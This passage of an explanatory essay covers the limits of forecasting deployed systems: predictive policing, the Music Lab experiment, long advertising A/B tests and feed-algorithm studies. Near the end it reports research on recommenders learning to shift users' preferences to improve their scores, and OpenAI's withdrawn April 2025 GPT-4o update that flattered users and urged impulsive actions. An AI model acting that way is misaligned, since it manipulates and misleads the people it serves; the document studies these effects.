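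A slow feedback loop would have been much harder to detect. The method changed from day to day, so the algorithm and the analyst both used records influenced by earlier patrols under both methods. If those patrols had gradually distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both sides of the comparison. Detecting it would require keeping whole areas on one method for years and checking the records against a survey of victims.

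The algorithm in the trial also used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually discover these crimes themselves, so the urn model would predict little runaway feedback from patrols. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to such data and say there may be reason for pessimism if forecasts use arrests or crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

### Records from cities that bought the software

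Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured part of the feedback loop in a large US jurisdiction. In November 2019, police there added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the boxes officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received with similar ones they never saw.

Patrol instructions reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000, and recorded traffic incidents probably rose too. The forecast used both car thefts and gunshot calls, so a patrol could lower the next prediction if thefts fell and raise it if gunshot calls increased. Serious crime fell by at least five times as much as gunshot calls rose, which suggests that patrols mainly lowered later predictions over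 short periods.

The boxes also changed often. Over about nine months, PredPol flagged 1,924 different boxes for day shifts, nearly half of them on fewer than six days. This makes it unlikely that patrols kept returning to the same few street corners, though a neighbourhood could still get constant attention if different boxes within it were flagged on different days.

In many places, police may have acted on the forecasts too rarely for a strong feedback loop to develop. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that in 11 departments that shared arrest data, the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not the software had made a prediction that day. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, told the reporters they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. This made the city a good place to test the software's accuracy,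 because patrols based on its predictions had hardly affected the outcomes.

The Markup checked predictions from February to December 2018 and left out the few boxes that an officer had visited.

| Crime | Predictions | Predictions that matched a report | Reported crimes that the software anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

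The percentages make the software look worse than it was, because it made far more predictions than there were crimes. Even a program that anticipated every robbery and assault once would have had a success rate of only 2.4%. But the software missed 86% of those crimes and 93% of burglaries, which is a poor result.

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which already sold a similar product, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described the results of place-based forecasting as mixed. Police also use forecasts to choose people. A September 2026 article on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any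 specific crime. If the units learned only from what those stops uncovered, they would have nothing like residents' reports of crime to correct the forecasts.

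## The Music Lab experiment and the limits of predicting popularity

Nobody can police the same city several times from the same starting point, so it is hard to check the urn model's range of outcomes against real patrols. But researchers have run a small music market many times with the same songs, using a separate group of people each time. For their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

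### Eight worlds and an independent group

Most visitors came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. The first experiment, with 7,149 people, ran from October to December 2004, and the second, with 7,192, ran until March 2005. In both experiments, the site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Visitors who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

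In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with each world's most downloaded songs at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition. They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song gets every download. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the differences in a song's share between all pairs of worlds. If a song gets 2%, 5% and 8% in three worlds, the differences are 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, and the average is 4. They also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times to measure how much two groups differ when nobody can see anyone else's choices.

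Songs' shares of downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group, and they differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, calculated further figures from the original data.

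| | Random grid with counts | List ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Gini coefficient above the independent group | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of a song's share with its share in the independent group | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of its share among the first 30 visitors with its share among later ones | 0.32 | 0.72 |

A song's quality predicted its later success better than the first 30 visitors' choices did when songs appeared in the random grid, but worse when they appeared in the ranked list. A website's layout can therefore determine whether researching the product before launch helps a forecaster much.

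The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because visitors were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. People also tend to pick songs near the top of any list, so the ranking probably had some effect unrelated to copying.

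### Why one history is not enough

Someone who saw only one world would know which song won, but not whether it would win again. The winner might even look like an obvious favourite, because visitors who can see each other's choices appear to agree more about music. More data about that world's songs or listeners would not show how much luck was involved. But if the same song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another, its quality cannot explain the difference.

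Companies that launch a recommender usually see only one of the histories that could have followed. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews. That is plausible, but reviews can also tell people about quality, and the experiment did not test their effect.

### Planted popularity and partial recovery

Researchers have also planted false popularity to see whether it lasts. In a later Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted the chart so that new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the most appealing songs eventually regained their popularity. Muchnik and colleagues gave random votes to more than 100,000 comments on a website similar to Reddit. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a false upvote made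 further upvotes more likely. A false downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to cancel them out.

In the original Music Lab worlds too, downloads came to match song quality more closely over time. Hashemi and colleagues, repeating an analysis by van de Rijt, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second, and it rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, offer a likely reason. Popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it, so a good song with few listeners could still get downloads from them.

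*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can regain the lead if enough people ignore popularity when they choose. Suppose 20% of people always choose the better of two songs, and the rest each copy a random person from the previous round. If the better song starts with 10% of choices, it gets 28% in the next round, then 42%, then 54%. But if the other 80% always choose whichever song is ahead, the better song rises to 20% and stays there. A site that promotes only its current number one makes the second outcome more likely.

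### Errors that double every month

Music Lab has the features that researchers usually associate with complex systems. Many people respond to one another, and their responses are nonlinear, or not proportional to the cause. Small early differences can therefore become large. Three early downloads can move a song to the top of a list, while three more change almost nothing for a song that already has 200.

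In some systems, the differences go on growing. Suppose a platform forecasts the share of viewing that a topic will get, and the forecast is useless once its error reaches 20 percentage points. If the error doubles every month, the forecast is useful for

log₂(20 ÷ starting error) months

With a starting error of 1 point, that is 4.3 months. With a starting error of 0.1 points it is 7.6 months, and with 0.01 points it is 11. Each tenfold improvement in the starting measurement adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3 months, and adding a year would require a measurement about 4,000 times better. The monthly doubling is an assumption for this example. If errors doubled once a year, the same tenfold improvement would add 3.3 years.

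A system is chaotic if small differences grow like this even though its rules involve no randomness. Weather is the standard example. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but they can give July's usual rainfall, because forecast errors stop growing once they are as large as the weather's normal variation.

With path dependence, by contrast, waiting improves forecasts. In Music Lab, early choices pushed the worlds apart, but the measured unpredictability stayed fairly stable as more visitors arrived. Forecasts in the urn model also improved once records had accumulated. A film's opening weekend is likewise a good guide to its total earnings, but that information comes too late to help a studio choose which film to make.

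Sometimes a forecaster's only problem is a lack of data. A record company that does not know which songs people like can play them to 1,400 listeners, and a larger sample will give a more accurate answer. But no sample, however large, would have shown which songs the first 30 visitors to a particular world would happen to download.

### How far a post will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) quantified the limits of predicting success. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites and predicted how many retweets each would get, using only information available before it was posted. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

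Predictions based only on content had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2, and adding how often the user's past tweets were retweeted raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, on a subset of tweets with complete data. Past success alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information combined, so Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining variation is chance.

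The score of 0.48 came from one set of models, and a better model might score higher. To estimate the highest possible score, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades, or chains of sharing, in an artificial network of 7 million users. They started each kind of post from the same user 1,000 times, much as Music Lab had rerun the same songs. If all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew everything except how chance would turn out, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. When contagiousness varied between posts by 15%, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew exactly how contagious each post was. This is probably because highly contagious posts vary enormously in how far they spread.

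Imperfect knowledge lowered the limit on predictive accuracy further. In simulations with equally contagious posts, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the forecaster's error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

These ceilings depend on a simple model of contagion that leaves out users' limited attention and clusters of friends. R² is also very sensitive to a few huge cascades. Fewer than 3% of the real cascades reached 10 retweeters, so a forecaster asked only whether a tweet would reach 10 could nearly always be right by answering no.

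### Predicting people's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children born in large American cities around 2000 and for their families. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique a team used.

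The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. To predict school grades at age 15, they could train their models on 2,121 children, and the best R² was 0.19. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were not more accurate. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this.

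No survey at age nine could have recorded Charles's term in the basement. Lundberg and colleagues call error from such missing information irreducible, because it remains even if a model makes the best possible use of its data. Learning error comes from failing to find the best prediction the data allow, and training on more children reduces it. Collecting more facts about each child can reduce irreducible error but increase learning error, because the model has more relationships to estimate. A fairly simple model that uses 1,000 facts and every pair of those facts must estimate 500,500 numbers.

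Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, used census data from around age 30 to predict how long 121,000 American men born in 1910 would live, and found that lifespans were even less predictable. They also cite a study that used 4,000 variables to predict people's social and economic status in midlife, with much more success. The table converts each R² into the reduction in typical error compared with always predicting the average.

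| What researchers predicted | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Midlife social and economic status | 0.50 | 29% |
| Retweets | 0.48 | 28% |
| Material hardship at age 15 | 0.23 | 12% |
| School grades at age 15 | 0.19 | 10% |
| Layoff of the child's main carer | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Age at death | 0.013 | 0.7% |

The range is wide, so a poor result for one outcome is weak evidence about another. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short horizons, such as a day, or when an outcome's earlier value is a good predictor of its next one. Many deployed systems work under these conditions. A hospital model that predicts six hours ahead leaves far less time for unexpected events than a forecast of grades six years ahead.

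### Larger models and simulated people

Newer AI models can use information that older methods could not. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions based on essays by people born in Britain in 1958 were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. Using such essays may reduce the error caused by facts that surveys fail to record. But essays cannot record accidents that happen after they are written, and a forecast can be better than an expert's and still be inaccurate.

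Researchers could also try to rerun history with simulated people. Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 language models, giving each simulated visitor an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. The visitors read the lyrics of 48 newly generated songs and recommended the ones they liked. When the songs were in random order, seeing earlier recommendations moved the visitors' choices away from the independent result about nine times as far, on average, as it had moved humans' choices, and four times as far when the list was ranked. Later choices did not reliably return to the songs the visitors had preferred independently. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model and the most extreme case, the first 30 visitors' choices from a ranked list had a correlation of 0.998 with all later choices.

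More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result in the ranked list. Newer models may therefore make better stand-ins for people. The human visitors had heard real songs, though, so some of the difference between models and people may come from the task.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve smaller models in games with known human results. In one game, players decide each round how much money to put into a shared pot. Eight of eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end. A simulation that is accurate only at the start is of little use for long-run forecasts. In another game, swapping the order in which the instructions listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

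### When totals are easier to predict

Outcomes can be predictable for groups even when they are hard to predict for individuals. Breen and Seltzer's model explained only 1.3% of the variation in lifespan, yet college graduates in their data lived almost three years longer on average than men with only elementary schooling. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that explained about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades but predicted average sizes almost perfectly.

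Averages are predictable when individual differences cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 users has a 50% chance of leaving a service within a year. If they decide independently, the share who leave will typically differ from 50% by half a percentage point. If they influence one another enough that any two decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the typical difference is 5 points, and adding more users hardly reduces it.

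Each Music Lab world had about 700 visitors, but their choices were linked, so a song's total downloads could vary widely between worlds. Inequality in downloads between songs was easier to forecast, because it rose in all eight worlds of both experiments. Someone who had seen a few worlds could have predicted that the next one would have bigger hits, but not which songs would become hits.

Many deployment questions are about aggregates, such as how many alerts a hospital's nurses will get in a week, how many complications treatment will prevent, how a navigation app will change a city's total emissions, or how unequally a video platform will distribute attention among creators. Past averages can help answer these questions if the forecaster accounts for the system's own effect on those averages. Other questions are about a single outcome, such as which creator will become famous or which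 of two similar districts will get most of the patrols.

The future beliefs of an online community are an average over many people, but they can be as hard to predict as a hit song if the members mostly listen to one another. A company that hosts thousands of separate communities may still be able to forecast the average across them. If its users all belong to one connected audience, the company has only one history to learn from.

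## Long experiments on advertising and social media feeds

A company with one connected audience cannot rerun its history, but it can run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a new version and compare them with the rest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 such tests a year, and that a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Companies care more about effects over the next quarter or year, and a few have run tests that long. Their tests of advertising have led to some of the best long-range forecasts of user behavior.

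### How Google measured what users learned

People learn to ignore adverts after seeing many poor ones, and to notice them after seeing good ones. A search company that adds adverts to its pages may therefore get more clicks at first and lose some of them later. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured this learning separately from the immediate effect.

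Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough. On any given day, the difference in clicks between the two groups depends both on what their pages show that day and on what the users have learned. The first effect is usually much larger, and it changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove these changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment:

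1. Both groups see the usual pages, which checks that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees pages with the new advertising and the other sees the usual ones.
3. Both groups see the same pages again.

In the last stage, any difference in clicks must come from what users experienced earlier. If users who had seen extra adverts click on 1.9% of adverts and the other users click on 2.0%, the extra adverts have made users 5% less likely to click.

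But this result arrives only after several months. To follow the learning as it happened, Google also showed the new advertising to a fresh random selection of users each day, for that day only. The researchers compared these users, who had seen the usual pages nearly all the time, with the long-exposed group on a day when both saw the new advertising.

They did this for ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

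L(t) = M(1 − e^(−kt))

Here L(t) is the change in willingness to click after t days, M is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. The speed was about the same for all ten changes, so a forecaster can estimate M from one measurement. If users typically complete half their learning in 40 days, and their willingness to click has fallen by 1.5% by then, it will eventually fall by about 3% in total. Without a known speed, a forecaster would need at least two measurements, as with Hardt's method for estimating feedback strength.

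Google also wanted to predict M without a three-month study. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the adverts users had previously seen or clicked drove the learning. They measured quality by the relevance of the advert and the quality of the page it led to. A short test can measure both, so a model could use them to predict the later change in clicking.

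If a change raises clicks by 4% at once but eventually makes users 6% less willing to click, the long-run result is 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978, or about 2% fewer clicks than before. Including the long-run effect can therefore reverse the decision to make the change. In 2011, Google changed its advertising auction to account for such long-run losses. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

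The forecasts worked for a fairly large class of changes to advertising, but changes to the page's visual design were much harder to predict. The model was also based on few observations, because each required a study of about three months.

### Pandora's 21 months of audio adverts

A three-month experiment would have been too short for Pandora, a US internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine combinations of three, four or six interruptions an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per interruption. A tenth group, the control, received the usual advertising. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout, and Pandora assigned new listeners as they joined.

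The group given the most adverts heard about 5.0 an hour, and the group given the fewest heard 2.7. By the final month, each additional advert per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. Listening time fell almost linearly as adverts increased, and the drop was about the same whether the extra adverts came in longer breaks or more frequent ones.

A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end of the experiment. The effect grew for a year and mostly settled after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three.

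How much that error matters depends on the decision. One more advert per hour was an increase of about 28%, so the total number of adverts heard would rise by about 25% even with 2.1% less listening. A forecast from the short test would have been badly wrong about listening but nearly right about total adverts. The error is more serious for a company worried about losing its audience, because 40% of the lost listening came from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month.

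The time needed also depends on the outcome measured. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that listening took over a year to stabilise, as in the earlier experiment, but paid subscriptions took less than six months.

More observational data would not have replaced the long experiment. Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects from differences in advertising that were not randomised, such as those between cities. These estimates were often biased, and some pointed in the wrong direction. For example, they suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, when the experiment showed an increase.

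### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Few companies can wait a year before every decision. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a method for forecasting a late outcome from several early measurements. The method uses one set of records to estimate how the early measurements relate to the late outcome, and a short experiment to measure how the new version changes the early measurements.

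Suppose a music service finds in last year's records that, on average,

hours a week next year = 1 + 0.5 × hours this week + 0.4 × active days this week

In a one-week test, a new version raises listening by 0.6 hours but lowers active days by one. The index predicts a change next year of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 hours a week. This is negative even though listening rose during the test, because the index also includes the lost day. Pandora's results suggest that active days are worth including, since only 18% of the eventual fall in listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service.

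Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, for which they had nine years of employment records. They hid the long-term results from the Riverside site and predicted them using records from three other sites. Using only the first six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

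The method works only if the early measurements capture every way the new version affects the late outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advert. If past adverts were informative, clicks predicted purchases because people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advert can raise clicks without making anyone more interested.

For example, suppose 10% of people who clicked on past adverts bought the product and nobody else did. A new advert raises the share of people who click from 2% to 6%, so the index predicts that purchases will rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. If all the extra clicks come from idle curiosity, purchases stay at 0.2%. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help, but the same error would return if an advert increased that time without increasing purchases.

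A second assumption is that the relation between early and late outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues proved that the two datasets cannot be used to test whether these assumptions all hold, because only the experiment includes the treatment and only the old records include the late outcome. A larger sample of either would make the forecast more precise but would not help check the assumptions.

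*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that researchers developed surrogate methods for short treatments, such as a training course. A permanent change, such as a new ranking algorithm, continues to affect users long after the test, so its later effects may not result from what they did in the first two weeks.

Despite these problems, the method can work well in practice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked it on 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. They used 14 days of data to predict the result after 63 days, and the predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 14-day forecast, 79% would also have been launched based on the 63-day result. None of the changes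 with a favourable forecast proved significantly harmful.

Two-week tests missed 35% of the changes that passed after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many good changes. This may be worthwhile, because Netflix could run up to four times as many tests if each lasted two weeks.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the tests found no significant effect over either period. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22% of what the index had to predict. And 63 days is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

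### When the early result has the wrong sign

The experts at the workshop largely agreed that short and long tests rarely point in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review at Microsoft that found no test in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction. The size of an effect often changes, but it is hard to find a better forecast than the early value of the outcome.

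They also list exceptions. Several involve the quality of what users see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality rules from some users' feeds | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube gave sensational videos a lower rank | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
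| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Less time on Facebook | More time after a year |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users returned less often |

A plausible common cause of these reversals is that users take time to react to a change in quality. A clickbait post gets clicks immediately, but users need time to learn that a feed is full of clickbait and to change their habits. The team that ran the notifications test reported in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that Facebook use recovered "little by little" over the year. A forecaster who knows that a change sacrifices quality for immediate activity therefore has reason to distrust a short test, even without knowing when the effect will reverse.

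It is uncertain how rare reversals are. Sigerson and colleagues think published work exaggerates how common they are because reversals make interesting stories. But companies usually stop tests with large early effects, good or bad, and reserve long tests for important changes, so the tests that continue are not representative of all tests. Platforms can learn something from a holdout group that receives none of the changes. Facebook has one, and Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that such groups measure the combined effect of many experiments. They do not show which change caused the result.

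### Facebook's 2018 change and the publishers

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and relatives. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but thought the time they did spend there would be more valuable to them.

In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* internal documents about the change. Facebook's scoring system had given one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Ten long comments from angry readers therefore added 300 points to a post's score, more than the 250 points from 250 likes.

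Facebook's researchers wrote that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. The researchers concluded that the change had unhealthy side effects on political content and news.

The evidence about publishers is weaker than the evidence from Pandora. It comes largely from what parties and publishers told Facebook, and no comparable group of publishers stayed under the old rules. Politics may also have become angrier for other reasons. Still, the publishers had a clear incentive to adapt, and a forecaster could have predicted that they would try to provoke more comments, but how much they would write and in what tone was much harder to predict.

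### Switching a feed algorithm off and on

Researchers working with Meta ran several randomised experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. In related experiments, removing reshared posts or reducing content from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

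People who had used an algorithmic feed for years might already have changed in ways that three months without it could not undo, so the algorithms may still have had a political effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching both to and from the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed.

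| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 | Down 0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | Up 0.12 | Up 0.02, not significant |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm on also made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

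The effects were unequal, and the lack of a detected effect in one group was not simply due to a small sample. That group, which could switch the algorithm off, was three times as large as the other, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back in the liberal direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off led to no significant change in the types of account people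 followed.

This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Users had chosen their original feed, so those who started on the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for reasons the survey did not record. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences did not remove this imbalance. The feed data also came from a much smaller group, and the effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The effect may differ in size on other platforms because X's algorithm and owner in 2023 were unusual.

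Given this result, a company that creates a holdout group years after launch, by removing the system from some existing users, measures only the effect of removal. To measure the effect of introducing the system, it needs people who have never used it, such as the new listeners whom Pandora assigned as they joined.

### Systems that score better by changing their users

A recommender can change its users without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues worried that a click predictor could improve its score by making users more predictable, and asked how such behaviour might arise in training. For example, if a user clicks on sport half the time and politics half the time, a program that predicts the next click is right about 50% of the time. If a second program shows the user mostly politics, and after three months the user chooses politics 90% of the time, that program can be right 90%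 of the time. A company that keeps whichever program has the better score will keep the one that narrowed the user's interests.

Krueger and colleagues showed that this can happen even when each program's own training rewards only immediate success. They built a simple environment in which a program could give up some reward now to improve its next situation, which training for immediate reward does not encourage. But when an outer procedure repeatedly copied the programs with the best results over a longer period, the programs could learn to give up immediate reward. Regularly moving programs between environments reduced the problem, because a program no longer benefited from its own earlier influence.

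Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that optimise for long-run engagement. In their simulations, such a recommender learned to move users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They proposed using records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before its release, and penalising changes too far from a chosen baseline. The penalised recommender influenced users less and still kept them engaged.

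Someone has to choose that baseline, since people's tastes also change without a recommender and some changes are welcome. Like the surrogate index, the prediction relies on past records, so it may miss the effects of a new recommender that influences users in a way no earlier one did.

There is good evidence outside simulation that deployed systems change users. Google's adverts changed how willing people were to click, and X's algorithm changed whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an independent experiment in which moving hostile political posts up or down the feed changed users' feelings towards the other party.

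*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations had large effects during the test, but these shrank soon after it ended and some disappeared. One possible reason for the contrast with X is that following an account changes every later feed, while listening to a recommended podcast does not necessarily change later recommendations.

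None of these experiments shows that a recommender learned to change people because the change improved its score. X's algorithm promoted posts with far more likes and comments, which alone could have exposed users to more activists. To test whether a recommender learns to change people for this reason, researchers would need to compare recommenders that differ only in whether users' later changes can improve their scores, and follow the users for months.

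### Effects that spread beyond the test group

Even a long A/B test can miss an effect that reaches both groups. Suppose a new ranking makes a feed more absorbing, so each person who has it spends 2 more minutes a day there. It also encourages angrier comments, which users in both groups read. If everyone had the new ranking, those comments would cut each person's time by 3 minutes a day, for a net loss of 1 minute, but the test would still show a 2-minute gain.

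In a test on half the users, the comments cost both groups 1.5 minutes. People with the new ranking spend 0.5 minutes more than before the test, and the others spend 1.5 minutes less. The difference is 2 minutes in favour of the new ranking. After a full launch, everyone spends 1 minute less. In general, if d is the direct effect and s is the effect that spreads at full adoption,

A/B test result = d

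effect of full launch = d + s

A larger or longer test of the same kind would only measure d more precisely. A navigation app can have the same problem, because drivers who don't use it also sit in the traffic it causes.

Producers' reactions are harder still to detect, because they may not occur during the test. Suppose angrier posts bring a publisher 20% more comments from readers with the new ranking and 5% fewer from readers with the old one. If 1% of readers have the new ranking, angrier posts reduce the publisher's total by almost 5%, so the publisher has no reason to change. Angrier posts increase the total only once more than 20% of readers have the new ranking. A company that tests the ranking on 1% of users will see no adaptation until it launches to everyone, and then a great deal. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that Google's tests cannot capture how advertisers and publishers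 react, because the tests randomise users.

Algorithms that learn during the test can also spread effects between groups. If one recommender trains on data from both groups, clicks by people using the new version change what people using the old version see. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating the data creates another error, because the test version may learn from different data than it will have after launch.

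Companies can capture more of these effects by randomising whole cities or communities, much as Music Lab gave each of its worlds a separate history, but the estimates are less precise. Suppose daily time has a standard deviation of 10 minutes across individual users and 2 minutes across city averages. A test with 10,000 independent users in each group has a standard error of 0.14 minutes. A test with ten cities in each group has a standard error of about 0.9 minutes, more than six times as large, however many people live in them. Randomising cities may also miss effects that cross city boundaries, such as those on a newspaper that has readers in all twenty cities and writes for the country as a whole.

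## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Chatbot companies also run A/B tests before a release. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on a small number of users, who liked it. The company released it to everyone but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic: it tended to agree with users or flatter them without good reason.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update, a short one called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning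 users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault was easy to see. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

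### How the update changed the reward

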